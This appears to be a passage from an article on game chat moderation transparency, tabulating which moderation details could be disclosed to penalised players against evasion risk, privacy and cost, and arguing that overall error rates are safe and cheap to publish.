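|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, word lists and model details | Yes | No | Abuse that gets through |
| Words that raised the score | Somewhat | No more than quoting the message | Little |
| The offending message | Little, since its author already knows it | Yes, in a small group | Storing the evidence |
| The rule broken | No | No | Almost none |
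| Human review of complaints | No | No | Staff time |
| Error rates by language or type of abuse | Slightly | No | Labelling more cases |
| Overall error and reversal rates | No | No | Checking a sample |

Publishing error rates by language carries a small risk, because abusers could learn where detection is weak. Roblox has nevertheless published such rates for its voice classifier.

An overall error rate doesn't help abusers evade moderation, because a player who learns that 5% of a company's penalties are mistaken still doesn't know which words get through. The rate also takes little work to estimate. If moderators found 50 mistakes in a blind review of 1,000 randomly chosen penalties, the true rate would probably lie between 3.6% and 6.4%. At five minutes per case, the review would take one moderator about two weeks.
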